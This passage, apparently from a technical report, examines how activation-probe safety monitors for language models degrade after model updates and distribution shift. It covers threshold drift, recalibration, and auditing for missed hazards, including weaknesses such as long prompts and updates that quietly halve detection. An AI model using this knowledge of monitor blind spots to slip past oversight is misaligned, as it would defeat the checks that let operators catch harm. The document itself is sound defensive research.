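For *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, altered the models in up to twelve ways, and reran the original probes on the same test cases. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, usually did little harm. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 tests and never fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. Fine-tuning with small sets of additional weights lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and made about one probe in seven unusable.

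Some probes were much more fragile than others. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for private information, but in only 8% of tests of probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the pattern that the old probes were meant to detect rather than erased it.

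Changing a model's generation settings may matter less than changing its weights. *D²-Monitor* (2026), a study of language models that fill in many masked tokens at once, found that a probe trained with one set of generation settings worked with others without retraining. The paper still treats calibration under distribution shift as a long-standing open problem.

Updating the model can also move a threshold's false positive rate far from its target while barely changing AUROC. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while replacing the model with another public version. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows the largest change in each direction.

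| Update to Mistral 7B | AUROC | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 0.917 to 0.911 | 1.0% to 15.1% | 39.6% to 79.1% |
| Chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | 1.0% to about 0.06% | 73.8% to 36.5% |

AUROC doesn't reflect these changes because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking. If the scores of harmless prompts followed a bell curve, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the share above the threshold from 1% to 15%.

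False alarms at least doubled in eight of nine tests that started from base models, which have not yet been trained to chat. In nine other tests, which mostly updated chat models, false alarms doubled in two and fell sharply in one. Operators usually update chat models, so the second set's three failures in nine, counting the sharp fall, are probably the better guide, although the two sets also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts.

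Resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim passed 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. In nine tests, this brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target, but it did not always restore detection. After the update from base to chat model, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

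Duan proposes a different repair, which also needs no labels. The operator runs both versions of the model on the same prompts, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Judged by AUROC, this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. But Shire and Kim found that one such map left the false positive rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. An operator who uses this repair still has to check the threshold.

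A similar idea can let a probe work on a completely different model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference texts. A probe trained on these angles in one model can work on another, even if the models have different numbers of layers. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original AUROC advantage over guessing. When probes predicted the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, AUROC stayed at about 96% on one dataset but fell from 89% to 73% on another. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained directly on the new model could detect the property well.

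### How much deterioration an override can bear

A shift matters to the clinic if it changes what the clinic should do. An override has positive net benefit when TPR × π is greater than FPR × (1 − π) × t/(1 − t). Solving for the false positive rate gives the highest rate at which the override still helps:

FPR < TPR × π/(1 − π) × (1 − t)/t

All of these rates should describe cases with reassuring answers, because the override acts only on those. In Gao's audit, one activation monitor for high-stakes requests had a true positive rate of 64.6% and a false positive rate of 2.0%. Suppose a hazard probe has the same rates and t is 5%.

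| Base rate | Highest acceptable false positive rate | The same, if detection falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When 1% of cases are hazards, the probe adds the equivalent of 5.4 caught hazards per 1,000 cases. At 0.1%, the same probe with the same threshold loses the equivalent of 0.4 caught hazards per 1,000 cases. At 0.2%, it helps if it works as well as it did in testing, but not if the shift from test cases to deployment halves its detection rate.

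The Mistral updates show how little warning an operator might get. With a base rate of 1% and t at 5%, switching from the base model to the chat model would reduce the probe's net benefit from 3.4 caught hazards per 1,000 prompts to almost zero. The true positive rate doubled, but the extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

A rarer hazard also requires more evidence that the probe is safe to use. At a base rate of 1%, 23 independent harmless cases without a false alarm would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 12.4%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would take about 250 such cases to show with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below 1.2%.

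### Choosing a response

The right fix depends on what has changed. After a model update, the old labels are still correct, so the operator can run the stored cases through the new model and recalculate the error rates. If patients write different kinds of messages, someone has to label new ones. If the definition of a hazard changes, someone has to relabel the old messages too. Until then, the operator still has to decide what to do with each alarm.

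One option is to set the score threshold for the worst plausible shift. In the 1,000 invented messages used for calibration, 6% are hazards, and with t at 5% the best threshold is 0.4. If hazards became ten times rarer, that threshold would do more harm than good, and 0.8 would be the best of the five considered.

| Act on scores of at least | Net benefit per 1,000 now | Net benefit if hazards are ten times rarer |
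|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39.5 | −2.3 |
| 0.6 | 36.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 28.4 | 1.3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 to prepare for the worst case loses 11.1 caught hazards per 1,000 messages as long as the shift does not happen, and gains 3.6 if it does. This makes sense only if the shift is more than about 75% likely. A threshold of 0.6 loses much less and still avoids harm. Raising the threshold is also the wrong precaution if the shift lowers the scores of real hazards, as long prompts did with averaging probes.

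Another option is to take a smaller action when an input looks unfamiliar. A clinic could have a nurse read flagged messages that are unusually long, while sending patients with other flagged messages straight to hospital. If the smaller action lowers t from 5% to 1% and still catches the hazard, the highest acceptable false positive rate at a base rate of 0.1% rises from 1.2% to 6.4%. The probe with a 2% false positive rate then becomes useful again. The drawbacks are that this takes up the nurse's time and delays care for patients who need help at once.

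This option works best when the operator knows which inputs cause trouble. If 5% of traffic were long prompts, the highest-token probe for Gemini would flag about 5% of all harmless traffic, and four in five of those false alarms would come from long prompts. Changing the action only for long prompts would address most of the false alarms. A general test for unfamiliarity is less selective. Shire and Kim used a statistical test to check whether an update had changed the scores of stored harmless prompts at all. It flagged 97% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, but also 46% of the other cases. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold after the update flagged 94% of the first group and 11% of the second.

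Recalibrating on fresh, labelled cases addresses the problem more directly, but it takes time and depends on good labels. When hazards are rare, a random sample contains plenty of harmless cases for estimating the false positive rate but few hazards for estimating the detection rate. Mislabelled cases can also push the threshold too high. Shire and Kim's method lets 1% of 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts, or ten, score above the threshold. If ten of the prompts are actually harmful and score very high, the threshold ends up above every harmless prompt. With ten such prompts in the sample, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

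The last option is to suspend the override and rely on the model's answers, which can also be wrong. In the earlier invented example of 200 messages, the probe caught 6 of the 9 hazards that Qwen's answers missed, with 17 false alarms. Suppose a shift reduces its catches to 3 and doubles its false alarms to 34. With t at 5%, the override still adds the equivalent of 6 caught hazards per 1,000 messages, and suspending it would lose that benefit. With that many false alarms, the clinic would do better to suspend the override only if the probe caught fewer than 2 of the 9 hazards.

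The same shift may also make the answers worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite classified prompts from their text, yet it missed 11% of attacks in short prompts and 55% in long ones. If a clinic has good reason to suspend its override, it could have a nurse read a larger share of the messages until the probe works again. This costs more than using either the probe or the answers alone, so the clinic should decide in advance when to start the extra review and what evidence would end it. For example, it could send all alarms to a nurse after every model update until the false positive rate on stored messages is back below the acceptable limit.

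### Finding the hazards that raise no alarm

Reviewing alarms reveals false positives but not misses, and it can make a failing probe look better. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful and an operator updates the Mistral chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2. The share of alarms that are correct would rise from 43% to 87%, and reviewers would have far fewer alarms to read. They might well conclude that the monitor had improved, although it would now catch only half as many harmful prompts.

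The operator can find misses by labelling a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, a nurse who reads one in 20 of the unflagged messages can expect to find about 10 hazards. If the probe's detection rate fell by half, she would find about 20. If the clinic investigated whenever she found 16 or more, it would investigate needlessly after about 5% of audits and detect the fall about 84% of the time. Each audit requires reading about 450 messages. If the nurse reads them soon after they arrive, she can also help the patients whose emergencies she finds.

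If the clinic read only the messages that patients complained about, it would miss patients who believed a false reassurance. It can read more of the long messages and more of those that arrive just after a model update, as long as it weights its sample as before.

Random audits need to cover many more messages when hazards are very rare. If only 0.6% of messages were hazards, the same audit would find about one missed hazard normally and two after the detection rate had halved, a difference that chance could easily produce. To supplement the audits, an operator can keep a set of known hazards out of training and score them again after every update. Shire and Kim tested this with 47 to 99 harmful prompts in each of three categories, using updates built to weaken detection in one category. Eight of the strongest updates cut detection by at least 10 points even after a threshold reset, and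 the test flagged all eight. Checks on AUROC and on harmless prompts both missed at least five of them. But a stored set contains only hazards that somebody has already recognised, so it cannot replace reading new messages.
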